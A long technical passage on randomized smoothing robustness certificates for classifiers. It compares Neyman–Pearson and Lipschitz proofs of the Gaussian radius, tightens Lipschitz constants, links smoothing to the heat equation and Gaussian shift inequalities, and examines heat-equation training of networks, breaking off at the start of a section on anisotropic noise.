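Salman and colleagues present their argument as an alternative, more concise proof of Cohen and colleagues' guarantee. It doesn't cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma or contain a likelihood ratio. It adds up slopes along the shift instead of comparing the two ends, and gets the same lowest possible probability, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

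But the exchange argument behind the slope bound is the Neyman–Pearson lemma for an infinitely small shift. Take δ = εu and write the point as t = x + σz. The likelihood ratio becomes

e^(ε(z·u)/σ − ε²/(2σ²)) ≈ 1 + ε(z·u)/σ

when ε is small. A threshold on the ratio is then a threshold on z·u, which is how the exchange argument chose its half-space. The inequalities match as well. Both multiply the difference between two classifiers by a quantity that changes sign at the boundary of the half-space, so that the product never does.

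Yang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Lipschitz proof, generalise it to other noise and describe its central step as "similar greedy reasoning" to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Levine and colleagues' version of the Lipschitz result starts from the lemma. Salman and colleagues' proof does not cite Neyman–Pearson, but describing it as "without Neyman–Pearson" suggests a more independent idea than the proof contains. It does require much less calculation, using one Gaussian integral and the chain rule instead of the four half-space probabilities that Cohen and colleagues compute, two around x and two around x + δ.

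With Gaussian noise, adding up the steepest possible slopes along the path gives a tight bound, because a half-space that has the steepest possible slope at one input has it at every point on the path. If different base classifiers had the steepest slope at different points, no single one could achieve the total, and the bound would be valid but loose.

Yang and colleagues' version of the argument shows where the loss could enter. Since p can't change faster than φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ per unit of distance, changing it by a small amount dp takes a move of at least σ·dp/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Bringing the top class down from p_A to one half therefore takes a distance of at least

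∫ σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) dp, taken from 1/2 to p_A,

which equals σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the one-class radius. For another noise distribution one replaces φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ by the steepest slope that this noise allows. Yang and colleagues call this the differential method. They warn that in general it is tight only for infinitely small shifts, although they prove it tight for several families of noise.

### What each proof makes easier

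The Neyman–Pearson proof is the better way to show that the radius is tight. It constructs the worst base classifier for a given δ while deriving the radius, so it already includes the construction with two half-spaces. It also applies to any two densities and needs no derivatives. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* extends the lemma to outputs between any two real numbers and notes that the lemma does not depend on the shape of the noise.

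Extra information about the base classifier is also easy to include. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a generalised lemma in which the base classifier must match its known probabilities under several noise distributions at once. Each added constraint can only shrink the set of possible base classifiers, so the bound never gets worse. It is less obvious how to add such constraints to a slope bound at x.

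The Neyman–Pearson approach requires finding the region where the likelihood ratio is below the threshold. For Gaussian noise this region is a half-space, but for most other noise its geometry is hard to handle, and Yang and colleagues can compute it exactly only when the noise is very symmetric. Even then they usually get a table of radii, whereas their differential method often gives a formula.

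The Lipschitz proof establishes a property of one function over the whole input space, which lets us use the ordinary rules for Lipschitz functions. For example, the maximum of several 1/σ-Lipschitz functions is also 1/σ-Lipschitz. We can therefore treat the highest probit score among the rival classes as a single function and derive the radius without considering each rival separately.

If the noise level σ varies from input to input, the usual radius remains valid as far as σ stays constant around x. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and present it as a further advantage of the Lipschitz proof, citing a result by Súkeník and colleagues that Neyman–Pearson proofs leave little freedom to vary σ. But the theorem doesn't depend on which proof one uses. Within a ball where σ is constant, the classifier is identical to one with that σ everywhere, so Cohen and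 colleagues' theorem applies directly. Sun and colleagues use this argument themselves to prove the version of their theorem for estimated probabilities. Súkeník and colleagues studied a difficulty that arises when σ differs between x and x + δ, which can't happen if σ is locally constant.

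## Why use the inverse Gaussian CDF and not the probability itself?

The smoothed probability p is itself a Lipschitz function of the input, so we could certify a radius without Φ⁻¹. The proof is shorter, and the radius is almost the same when the top two classes have probabilities near one half. The radii differ when the top class is nearly certain, because a Lipschitz bound on p can never certify a radius above 1.25σ, however close p_A is to 1.

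### A Lipschitz bound on p

Salman and colleagues prove such a bound as their Lemma 1, before the lemma about Φ⁻¹. With σ written out, it says that p is √(2/π)/σ-Lipschitz. Stein's formula gives the slope of p along u as E[h(x + σZ)(Z·u)]/σ. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the product h·(Z·u) never exceeds |Z·u|, so

slope of p along u ≤ E|Z·u| / σ = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.798/σ,

where √(2/π) is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number.

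The bound holds for each class separately, so the certified radius is the margin p_A − p_B divided by twice the Lipschitz constant, or about 0.627σ(p_A − p_B). In the running example, the margin is 0.84 and σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.263, compared with the tight radius R of 0.709.

*Lecture 14* proves the same lemma as a warm-up, but the radius in its corollary is wrong. The corollary multiplies the margin by √(1/(2σ²)), where the lemma gives σ√(π/8). The printed factor shrinks as the noise grows, although the radius should grow. In the running example it gives a radius of 1.19, well beyond R, so the certificate would be false for some base classifiers.

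### Halving the constant

The bound in Lemma 1 is also twice as large as it needs to be. When Z·u is negative, h·(Z·u) is at most 0, because h can't be negative, but the proof bounds it by |Z·u|, which only an output of −1 could reach. The constant √(2/π)/σ is therefore tight for outputs between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as h's range of 0 to 1.

To fix this, subtract one half from h. Z·u averages to zero, so the subtraction leaves the slope unchanged:

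slope of p along u = E[(h(x + σZ) − 1/2)(Z·u)] / σ.

Now h − 1/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the same step as before gives

slope of p along u ≤ E|Z·u| / (2σ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.399/σ.

No Lipschitz constant smaller than 0.399/σ works for all base classifiers, because for a half-space whose boundary passes through x, the smoothed probability p is 1/2 at x and its slope there is φ(0)/σ ≈ 0.399/σ. Using this halved constant doubles the radius to σ√(π/2)(p_A − p_B), or 0.526 in the running example.

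Delattre and colleagues obtained the same factor of 2 but attribute it to an additional assumption that the base classifier is Lipschitz. They call the assumption light because the base classifier's constant can be arbitrarily large and doesn't appear in the final bound. But a hard classifier that returns more than one label has no Lipschitz constant, so under their assumption the better bound would not cover the classifiers that people most often smooth. The argument above uses only the range of h, so it covers them.

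Their own proof doesn't need the assumption for this step either. It pairs each noise vector Z with its mirror image Z′, which has the opposite component along u and is otherwise the same. Both are equally likely, so

slope of p along u = E[(Z·u)(h(x + σZ) − h(x + σZ′))] / (2σ).

Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, which halves the constant. The Lipschitz assumption separately limits the same difference and improves the bound further when the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant is small. Delattre and colleagues describe 1/(σ√(2π)) in an appendix remark as the bound without the Lipschitz assumption.

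They also show that the whole vector of smoothed probabilities is Lipschitz with constant 1/(σ√π). The mirror-image argument works again because two vectors of class probabilities are at most √2 apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues' rule divides the margin by √2 times the Lipschitz constant, which again gives σ√(π/2)(p_A − p_B), so bounding the vector instead of the separate scores doesn't improve the result here.

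Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) also use the larger constant in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. They study classifiers built from a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. Such a classifier adds noise to the input, has the model remove it once for each candidate class, and picks the class with the smallest error. Their Lipschitz constant for the classifier's scores is proportional to √(2/π) + 2/√D, where D is the number of coordinates and the √(2/π) comes from Lemma 1. That term can be halved because the squared error per coordinate also lies between 0 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, this reduces the sum from 0.834 to 0.435, which would make every radius certified from it 92% larger. In the same appendix, Chen and colleagues derive the halved constant for ordinary smoothing from a worst-case step function, before they impose any Lipschitz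 condition.

### When the top two classes are close

Salman and colleagues remark that their two lemmas give the same guarantee for small gaps p_A − p_B. This is true if the constant in Lemma 1 is halved, but the printed constant gives a radius half as large. For p_A = 0.51 and p_B = 0.49, the tight radius and the radius from the halved constant are both 0.0251σ, while the printed constant gives 0.0125σ.

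It also needs both probabilities to be near one half, which a small gap doesn't guarantee when there are many classes. With p_A = 0.21 and p_B = 0.19, the gap is still 0.02, so the halved constant gives the same 0.0251σ, but the tight radius is now 0.0357σ because a probability near 0.2 can't change as fast as one near 0.5.

Salman and colleagues note that Lemma 1 gives a radius of at most ½√(π/2), or about 0.627, at σ = 1, while the radius from the lemma about Φ⁻¹ grows without bound as the gap between the top two class probabilities approaches 1. Halving the Lipschitz constant in Lemma 1 raises its maximum radius to 1.253, which is still finite.

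### Turning a slope bound into a radius

Using p and using Φ⁻¹(p) are two cases of one method. *Lecture 14* shows that we can apply any increasing function m to the probabilities. If m(p(x)) is L-Lipschitz for every class, the certified radius is (m(p_A) − m(p_B))/(2L). Choosing m(p) = p gives the linear bound, and choosing m = Φ⁻¹ gives R.

A bound on the slope of p tells us which scale to choose. Suppose that the gradient of p has length at most B(p)/σ, where B may depend on the value of p. By the chain rule, m(p(x)) has slope at most m′(p)·B(p)/σ. Choosing m′ = 1/B makes this limit 1/σ at every value of p. If we start the scale at one half, where the top class loses its guaranteed majority, we get

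m(p) = ∫ dq/B(q), taken from 1/2 to p,

and the one-class radius is σ·m(p_A). This is the integral from Yang and colleagues' differential method, with a general B in place of φ(Φ⁻¹(q)).

The recipe accepts any valid B, and a smaller B gives a larger radius. We compare three.

The halved Lipschitz bound is a constant, B = 1/√(2π). The integral is then √(2π)(p − 1/2), so the radius is proportional to p − 1/2.

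**The Cauchy–Schwarz bound.** Since Z·u averages to zero, we can subtract p from h instead of one half, so the slope is E[(h − p)(Z·u)]/σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this expectation is at most the standard deviation of h times that of Z·u, which is 1. The variance of h is E[h²] − p², and h² ≤ h because h lies between 0 and 1, so the variance is at most p − p². Therefore B(p) = √(p(1 − p)), and the radius is

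σ(2·arcsin√p − π/2).

The exchange argument gave the sharp bound B(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Substituting q = Φ(z) turns dq into φ(z)dz, which cancels the φ(z) in the denominator, so the integral is Φ⁻¹(p). We therefore derive the inverse Gaussian CDF from the recipe instead of guessing it.

The table gives the one-class radii in units of σ. Its top row uses the constant printed in Lemma 1.

| Bound | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | Limit p = 1 |
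|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, printed constant | 0.125 | 0.501 | 0.614 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| Linear, halved constant | 0.251 | 1.003 | 1.228 | 1.251 | 1.253 |
| Arcsine | 0.201 | 0.927 | 1.370 | 1.508 | 1.571 |
| Sharp | 0.253 | 1.282 | 2.326 | 3.090 | infinite |

The radius from the halved linear bound is about 1% smaller than the sharp radius at p = 0.6, 22% smaller at p = 0.9, and 60% smaller at p = 0.999.

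The arcsine bound is worse than the halved linear bound until p reaches about 0.95, because at p = 1/2 it allows a slope of 0.5/σ when the true maximum is 0.399/σ. It is never exact, because equality in Cauchy–Schwarz would require h − p to be proportional to Z·u, but h is bounded and Z·u is not. Since both slope bounds are valid, we can also use the smaller one at each p, switching from the constant to Cauchy–Schwarz at p = 0.80, but the radius still never exceeds 1.68σ.

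### What near-certainty is worth

When p = 0.99, 1% of the noisy copies receive another label. In the worst case, all of these copies lie as far as possible in the attacker's direction. The top 1% of a Gaussian averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the slope of p is at most 0.01 × 2.67/σ, or 0.027/σ. The linear bound still allows a slope of 0.399/σ, fifteen times as much.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound accounts for only 1% of the copies being left, but it uses only the variance of the noise. It allows a slope of 0.099/σ, which would require those copies to lie 9.95 standard deviations out on average. A Gaussian puts only about 10⁻²³ of its probability that far out. The sharp bound is smaller because it also uses how thin Gaussian tails are.

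Whether the radius is bounded depends on how fast B falls to zero as p approaches 1. Let q = 1 − p be the total probability of the other classes. With a constant B, the distance an attacker needs to raise q from zero to some small value is proportional to that value. With the arcsine bound, B is about √q, and the distance is about 2σ√q. Both distances vanish as q shrinks, so increasing p when it is already close to 1 adds almost nothing to the radius. With the sharp bound, B is about q√(2·ln(1/q)) for very small q, so the integral of 1/B diverges at q = 0 and the radius grows like σ√(2·ln(1/q)).

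If p = 1 at one input, then p = 1 at every input, so the correct radius is infinite. A method that returns a finite radius in this case loses information.

The sharp radius tends to infinity as p approaches 1, but it grows slowly. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ, and raising it further to 0.9999 adds another 0.63σ. At one error in a million noisy copies, the radius is 4.75σ. A radius of 10σ would require an error probability below 10⁻²³.

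*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) makes the same contrast between the smoothing radius, which grows without limit, and Tsuzuku and colleagues' margin rule, which is linear in the probability. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25. With the linear bound, that figure would be zero, because no radius could exceed 0.313. Salman and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers on adversarially perturbed as well as noisy images, with σ no larger than 1, and reached 28% certified accuracy at radius 2. The linear and arcsine bounds would certify none of those images at that radius. The linear bound would need σ of at least 1.6 to reach radius 2, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

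For a half-space, σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is exactly the distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign on the far side. Brau and colleagues discuss networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers, and point out that a 1-Lipschitz score underestimates the distance to the boundary wherever its slope is below 1. The smoothed probability of a half-space is steepest at the boundary, so a linear bound based on that maximum slope underestimates the distance everywhere else. At p = 0.999 the boundary is 3.09σ away, but the linear bound certifies only 1.25σ.

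The half-space example also shows that no other scale can do better than Φ⁻¹. Let m be any increasing scale on which every smoothed probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz. For a half-space, the closest points where p equals p_A and p_B are σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) apart. Over that distance, m(p(x)) can change by at most Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), so the gap between the classes is no larger on the scale m than on the Φ⁻¹ scale.

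This argument is specific to Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance. Yang and colleagues give an example with a different noise distribution and distance measure, in which the steepest slope is constant except at extreme values of p. In that case, their method produces the linear radius.

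## What does the heat equation reveal about smoothing?

The sections above held σ fixed and varied the input. When σ also varies, the smoothed probability obeys the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads, with the base classifier as the starting temperature. This equation gives a rule for combining noise levels and a second proof of the 1/σ bound that doesn't require finding a worst-case classifier. It also connects the bound to older mathematics where it had already appeared.

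### Noise level as elapsed time

The Weierstrass transform of a function is its convolution with a Gaussian. At each input, the transform is a weighted average of the function's values, with Gaussian weights centered on that input. Karl Weierstrass used it in 1885 to prove that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. Textbooks often fix the Gaussian's variance at 2, but here the variance is σ², and p is the transform of h.

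Set t = σ² and write

u(x, t) = E[h(x + √t·Z)],

so that u(x, σ²) is the smoothed probability p(x). In the earlier proofs t was a noisy copy of the input, but from now on it is time. Then

u_t = ½Δu,

where u_t is the rate of change over time at a fixed input, and the Laplacian Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u over all d coordinates. The Laplacian is positive where u lies below the average of its immediate surroundings, so cold spots warm up and hot spots cool down. To check the equation, write t for σ² in the noise density γ(v) and differentiate. Both γ_t and ½Δγ equal γ(v)·(‖v‖²/(2t²) − d/(2t)), and u is an average of such densities weighted by h.

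The one-dimensional step function gives the initial temperature of a long metal rod, which is 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left. After time t, the temperature at position x is Φ(x/√t), the smoothed step.

Since t = σ², the equation also implies that p changes at the rate σΔp as the noise level σ increases. For the half-space whose boundary is 0.641 from x, for example, the graph of p curves downwards at x, so more noise lowers p there.

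### Fine detail goes first

Suppose a soft base classifier h returns ½ + ½cos(2πx₁/ℓ), which forms stripes with spacing ℓ along the first coordinate. The second derivative of a cosine is a negative multiple of the same cosine, so the heat equation preserves the pattern and multiplies its height by e^(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). At σ = 0.5 and a spacing of 2, the smoothed classifier p still varies between 0.35 and 0.65. With a spacing of 1, p stays between 0.496 and 0.504, and with a spacing of 0.5, the stripes shrink to about three billionths of their original height. Any well-behaved h is a mixture of such waves, and the short waves produce its narrow features.

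Yu describes how a function has more derivatives the faster its short waves die out as their frequency increases. A Gaussian shrinks these waves faster than any power of the frequency, so p has derivatives of every order at any σ above zero.

A robustness certificate requires a numerical bound on the slope of p, which infinite differentiability alone doesn't provide. At σ = 0.01, p is infinitely differentiable but may still climb at a rate of 40 per unit of distance.

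### Peaks only fall

Where u is highest, its Laplacian can't be positive, so the temperature there doesn't rise. This is the maximum principle, and it implies that as σ grows, the highest value of p over all inputs can't increase and the lowest can't decrease.

In the earlier example of a classifier that returns A everywhere except in a sliver between −0.05 and 0.05, the other class has its highest smoothed probability at the centre of the sliver. That peak drops below one half at σ = 0.074. By the maximum principle, the peak cannot rise as σ increases, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere at every larger noise level. The principle also implies that if one output h is at least as large as another at every input, the same holds for their smoothed versions.

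### How noise levels add

Heating for time t₁ and then for time t₂ is the same as heating for t₁ + t₂. In terms of noise, smoothing with σ₁ and then with σ₂ equals smoothing once with

√(σ₁² + σ₂²),

because the sum of two independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian and their variances add. Noise levels of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore combine to 0.5.

The rule holds for smoothed probabilities but fails if a majority vote is taken between the two rounds. With the sliver, a vote after the first round at σ = 0.3 returns A everywhere, so the second round gives A a probability of 1 at every input. Passing on the probabilities instead gives A a probability of 0.92 at the centre, the same as a single round at σ = 0.5.

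It also shows that the 1/σ bound can be looser than necessary. Someone who knows only that the second round used σ = 0.4 gets a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the probit score. The tighter bound of 1/0.5 = 2 holds because the second round started with a function that was already smooth.

### A proof by cooling

The exchange argument gives the steepest possible slope at a single noise level, while the heat equation describes how the slope changes as the noise level rises from zero.

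Let v = Φ⁻¹(u) be the probit score as a function of input and time, so u = Φ(v). The chain rule gives u_t = φ(v)·v_t. Since φ′(v) = −v·φ(v), it also gives

Δu = φ(v)·(Δv − v‖∇v‖²).

Putting both into the heat equation and cancelling φ(v) leaves

v_t = ½Δv − ½v‖∇v‖².

Now let w = ‖∇v‖², the squared slope that we want to bound. Its rate of change is w_t = 2∇v·∇v_t, and substituting the equation for v_t gives

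w_t = ∇v·∇(Δv) − v∇v·∇w − w².

Geometers know the next step as Bochner's identity, which in flat space is only the product rule. It says that ∇v·∇(Δv) equals ½Δw minus the sum of the squares of all second derivatives of v. That sum is never negative, so we can drop it:

w_t ≤ ½Δw − v∇v·∇w − w².

Consider the input where w is largest. There ∇w = 0 and Δw ≤ 0, so w_t ≤ −w². The largest squared slope therefore falls at least as fast as a solution of y′ = −y². If y starts at y₀, that solution is y(t) = 1/(t + 1/y₀), which is below 1/t for every starting value. Hence

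w ≤ 1/t = 1/σ²,

and the probit score has slope at most 1/σ.

The bound doesn't depend on the starting slope, so it can cover hard classifiers, whose slope is infinite at the start. The −w² term, which comes from the change of scale, removes this dependence. If we apply the same steps to u itself, no such term appears, and the maximum principle shows only that the largest slope of u never increases, which gives no useful bound when that slope starts at infinity.

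For a half-space with its boundary at x₁ = 0, the score is v = x₁/√t = x₁/σ. Its second derivatives are all zero, so dropping their squares changed nothing, and w equals 1/t for all inputs and times.

### What happens at time zero

The argument as given has three gaps. For a hard classifier, v is infinite at time zero. Even at later times, v can be unbounded. On an infinite space, w may approach its supremum far away without reaching it anywhere.

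To close the first two gaps, we replace h with (1 − 2ε)h + ε for a small ε, which keeps the output between ε and 1 − ε, and start at a small time t₀ > 0 instead of at zero. By the composition rule, running the heat equation from u at time t₀ for a further t − t₀ gives u at time t. At t₀, u is smooth, has bounded derivatives of every order, and lies between ε and 1 − ε. So v and its derivatives are bounded for all t ≥ t₀.

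For the third gap, we subtract δ(√(1 + ‖x‖²) + Ct) from w, where δ > 0 is small and C is a constant. The difference tends to minus infinity far from the origin, so it has a maximum. Because the coefficient v∇v is bounded, we can choose C large enough to outweigh what the square-root term adds to the equation. Letting δ go to zero gives w ≤ 1/(t − t₀). We then let t₀ and ε go to zero. At any fixed input and positive time, u lies strictly between 0 and 1 unless h is constant almost everywhere, so the slopes converge and the bound holds for the original h. As in the first proof, h need only be measurable.

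*Entropy and heat kernel bounds on a Ricci flow background* (2020) contains nearly the same proof, including the steps with ε and t₀, for a closed curved space whose shape changes over time. Bochner's identity then has an extra curvature term, which the assumption on how the space changes cancels. The proof shows that if the slope of √t·v is at most 1 at some time, it stays at most 1. For a half-space, √t·v is the distance to the boundary. The theorem can start from a function that already satisfies such a bound, so it could be applied to a Lipschitz base classifier.

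### Was the smoothing result already known?

It was, at least by 1999, in work on probability that has nothing to do with classifiers. Bobkov (1999), in *The Size of Singular Component and Shift Inequalities*, studied how much the probability of a set can change when a distribution shifts. For the standard Gaussian measure, a set A of probability p and a shift a, the inequality reads

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖a‖) ≤ P(A + a) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖a‖),

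with equality for half-spaces perpendicular to a. Bobkov credits these optimal limits to a still earlier paper, and proves that such an inequality for sets is equivalent to one for functions with values between 0 and 1. Apply the function version to f(z) = h(x + σz). Its average is p(x), and shifting it by δ/σ gives p(x + δ), so

Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + ‖δ‖/σ.

This is the Lipschitz result, including its constant and its extension to soft classifiers. The same paper has the slope version, ‖E∇f‖ ≤ I(E f), where

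I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

is the Gaussian isoperimetric function, the same expression that limited the slope of p in the first proof. Even the method is familiar: the half-space turns up as the set of given probability that maximises the average of a linear function. The 2019 papers were new in turning the inequality into a certificate for classifiers, with experiments to go with it.

The name of I comes from a different theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, attribute to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1974) and Borell (1975). It concerns enlargement. If a set has Gaussian probability p, then the set of all points within distance r of it has probability at least

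Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

This formula is a lower bound, though it looks like the upper bound in the shift inequality and half-spaces are again the extreme case. The smoothing certificate doesn't follow directly from isoperimetry because it needs an upper bound.

In the running example, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, so one noisy copy in ten gets a label other than A. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.641 of a point with another label, and at least 76% lie within 1. An attacker who could move every noisy copy separately could therefore overturn the majority with moves of about 0.641, whatever the base classifier. The real attacker moves the input, which shifts all the copies by the same δ. By the shift inequality, no common shift shorter than 0.641 can overturn the majority. The two attackers need the same distance only for a half-space, because there every copy's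 shortest route to the boundary points the same way.

Isoperimetry is also used to bound how robust classifiers can be to adversarial examples. If inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and a classifier misclassifies some of them, many more must lie close to an error. Zhang and Evans argue that such bounds overstate how robust classifiers can be, because the calculation ignores the labels and allows errors to lie in a half-space far from any class boundary, where a trained model would rarely make them.

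Bakry and Ledoux (1996), in *Lévy-Gromov's isoperimetric inequality for an infinite dimensional diffusion generator*, carried Gaussian isoperimetry over to a broad class of random processes, with the heat flow among them. Their method follows a quantity along the flow instead of comparing sets. The same technique leads to a bound in the direction that smoothing needs:

I(p(x))² − (E[I(h(x + σZ))])² ≥ σ²‖∇p(x)‖².

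The derivation splits the heating time t = σ² into two parts. Let F(s) be the value at x after heating h for time t − s, applying I, and heating again for time s. Then F(0) is I(p(x)), and F(t) is the average of I(h) over the noise. Because I″ = −1/I, F falls at a rate equal to half the average of ‖∇g‖²/I(g), where g is h after the first heating. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at least ‖∇p‖²/F. So F² falls at a rate of at least ‖∇p‖², and by at least σ²‖∇p‖² over the whole time.

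*On gradient bounds for the heat kernel on the Heisenberg group* (2007) states this inequality for a space in which motion is possible only in certain directions, with an extra constant for that geometry. In ordinary space the constant is 1. If we drop the second term on the left, we get ‖∇p‖ ≤ I(p)/σ, the slope bound from the first proof. For a hard classifier the second term is zero, since I(0) = I(1) = 0. For a soft one it is positive and tightens the bound. If p_A = 0.9 and the average of I(h) is 0.1, the slope at σ = 0.5 is at most 0.29 instead of 0.35. If the base classifier returns 0.9 everywhere, the two terms on the left cancel and the inequality correctly gives a slope of zero.

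Richard Hamilton's gradient estimate of 1993, for positive solutions of the heat equation with a known upper limit, comes close without reaching the same constant. For a solution between 0 and 1 in flat space it says, in the present notation,

‖∇p‖ ≤ p·√(2·ln(1/p))/σ.

*Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) derives the equivalent statement for a related flow, which is that √(ln(1/p)) is Lipschitz with a constant that becomes 1/(σ√2) after rescaling. Bobkov proves that I(p) is at most p·√(2·ln(1/p)), so the probit bound is always at least as strong as this one.

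The logarithmic bound would still give a usable certificate. Applied to 1 − p, the total probability of the other classes, it gives a one-class radius of 0.484 in the running example, compared with 0.641 from the sharp bound with Φ⁻¹. At p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the two radii are 0.93 and 1.16. Unlike the radius from the linear bound, the radius from the logarithmic bound grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. *Entropy and heat kernel bounds on a Ricci flow background* presents its theorem, which is the sharp bound, as a slight but important improvement on earlier estimates by Zhang and by Cao and Hamilton.

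### Training a network to follow the heat equation

Since the smoothed probabilities solve the heat equation, one might train a single network to solve it and skip the sampling. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman tried this in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks* (2020) and simplified the method in *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020).

They start from an accurate network f, set the training labels aside, and train a new network g to stay close to f while keeping its own gradient small. The loss, averaged over training images, is

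½‖g(x) − f(x)‖² + λ(σ²/10)‖∇g(x)‖².

The trained g then replaces f, and the procedure repeats for five steps. The factor λ is set by hand. Campbell and colleagues found that the first term could be far larger than the second early in training, so they scaled the second up.

By the calculus of variations, a function g that minimises the evenly weighted average of ½(g − f)² + (c/2)‖∇g‖² over the whole space satisfies g − f = cΔg. With c = σ²/10, solving this equation for g is one step of a standard numerical scheme for the heat equation, and five steps cover the time σ².

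The loss they used doesn't match that constant. With c = σ²/10, the penalty should be σ²/20, but the printed penalty is twice that even before it is multiplied by λ. On CIFAR-10 they set σ = 0.1 and λ = 5, which makes the penalty ten times too large. An exact solution would then correspond to a noise level of about 0.32, but they certified with σ = 0.1. On ImageNet they set λ = 100 and replaced the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the calculation no longer applies directly.

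In the derivation, Campbell and colleagues also assume that images are spread roughly evenly over the input space. For a general density ρ, the minimiser satisfies g − f = c(Δg + ∇(ln ρ)·∇g), which has an extra drift term. The assumption is strong because natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel values. Away from the images, the loss puts no direct constraint on the network.

*Adversarial Boot Camp* reduced the procedure to one pass over the ImageNet training set, with noise added to half the images. Its loss compares the two networks' probabilities but penalises the gradient of the new network's raw scores. The resulting network ranked the correct label among its top five for 86.1% of unperturbed test images, compared with 85.3% for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier and 78.8% for Salman and colleagues'.

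The two papers also report how far projected gradient descent, a standard attack, had to move an image to cause an error. On ImageNet, an error means the correct label drops out of the top five predictions.

| Model | CIFAR-10, median distance | ImageNet, median distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| Heat-equation training, five steps | 0.77 | 2.29 |
| Heat-equation training, one pass | – | 2.76 |
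| Smoothing, trained on noisy images | 0.74 | 2.68 |
| Smoothing, trained on attacked noisy images | 0.77 | 3.56 |

The CIFAR-10 differences are small, even between the ordinary network and the rest. On ImageNet, gradient regularisation clearly made the network harder to attack, by about as much as smoothing with noisy training did. Campbell and colleagues had to stop the five-step ImageNet training early, after about two days per step.

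### Does the certificate survive the approximation?

The experiments in both papers certify the trained network's smoothed version, which adds noise and takes a vote, although the papers describe the network as certified with a single run. To compute radii, Campbell and colleagues ran Cohen and colleagues' sampling algorithm on the trained network, leaving out only the preliminary sample that guesses the top class. The resulting radii don't apply to the label that the network gives in one run.

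Classifying a CIFAR-10 image on a CPU took 0.005 seconds, compared with 0.048 seconds for ordinary smoothing, but certifying one took 13.6 seconds, compared with 13.7 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

The sampled radii show that the training made networks better suited to smoothing. In *Adversarial Boot Camp*, one training pass raised the median radius of an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 0.08 to 0.42 at σ = 0.25.

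The papers also give a bound that needs no sampling. If a network's outputs are exactly the Gaussian averages of some function with values between 0 and 1, then no perturbation shorter than σ√(π/2) times the margin can change the label. This is the linear radius with the halved constant. Two errors in the proof cancel. It uses the unhalved constant from Lemma 1 of Salman and colleagues, and it omits the factor of 2 for a rival class whose score rises as the top one falls. The bound is therefore correct for exact averages, which a trained network only approximates.

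One can test how much this matters in a case that is easy to solve. Let f be the one-dimensional step function, spread the data evenly, and minimise ½(g − f)² + (σ²/2)‖∇g‖² exactly. This is an idealised version of the one-pass loss, with both terms applied to the same output. The solution for positive x is

g(x) = 1 − ½e^(−x/σ).

This is the step function smoothed with Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak where a Gaussian's is rounded. At the point where g = 0.6, the boundary is 0.223σ away, but the Gaussian formula σΦ⁻¹(0.6) gives a radius of 0.253σ and the linear bound gives 0.251σ. Both radii are too large, so both certificates are false even though the optimisation was perfect.

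A certificate could allow for the error if someone knew its size. Suppose that every output of the network is within η of the true smoothed probability, at x and throughout the region that we want to certify. If the network's top output at x is q, the true probability there is at least q − η, and the network keeps its label as long as the true probability stays above ½ + η. Within that region the prediction is therefore safe up to the distance

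σ(Φ⁻¹(q − η) − Φ⁻¹(½ + η)).

For q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, an error of at most 0.01 reduces the radius from 0.641 to 0.601, and an error of at most 0.05 reduces it to 0.455. The same error reduces the radius more for more confident predictions, because the probit scale magnifies small differences near 1. At q = 0.999, an error of 0.01 reduces the radius from 1.55 to 1.13.

Neither paper provides such an η. The training loss measures the discrepancy only on average and only around training images, whereas an attacker can search for the input where it is largest. Proving that the discrepancy stays below 0.01 at every point near x would require bounding a large network's behaviour throughout that neighbourhood, which is the problem smoothing was meant to avoid.

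## Does the argument carry over to other noise, varying noise and other outputs?

The 1/σ bound assumes Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction and at every input. Other fixed noise distributions also give certificates, with a different limit on the slope and often a different measure of distance. If the noise level depends on the input, the proof fails. The output does not have to be a class probability, since the lemma covers any quantity between 0 and 1.

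### Gaussian noise with a different size in each direction

Let the noise vector be Σ^(1/2)Z, a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is diagonal, each coordinate i simply has its own noise level σ_i. As before, we measure the input in units of the noise. With h̃(z) = h(Σ^(1/2)z), smoothed with standard Gaussian noise to give p̃,

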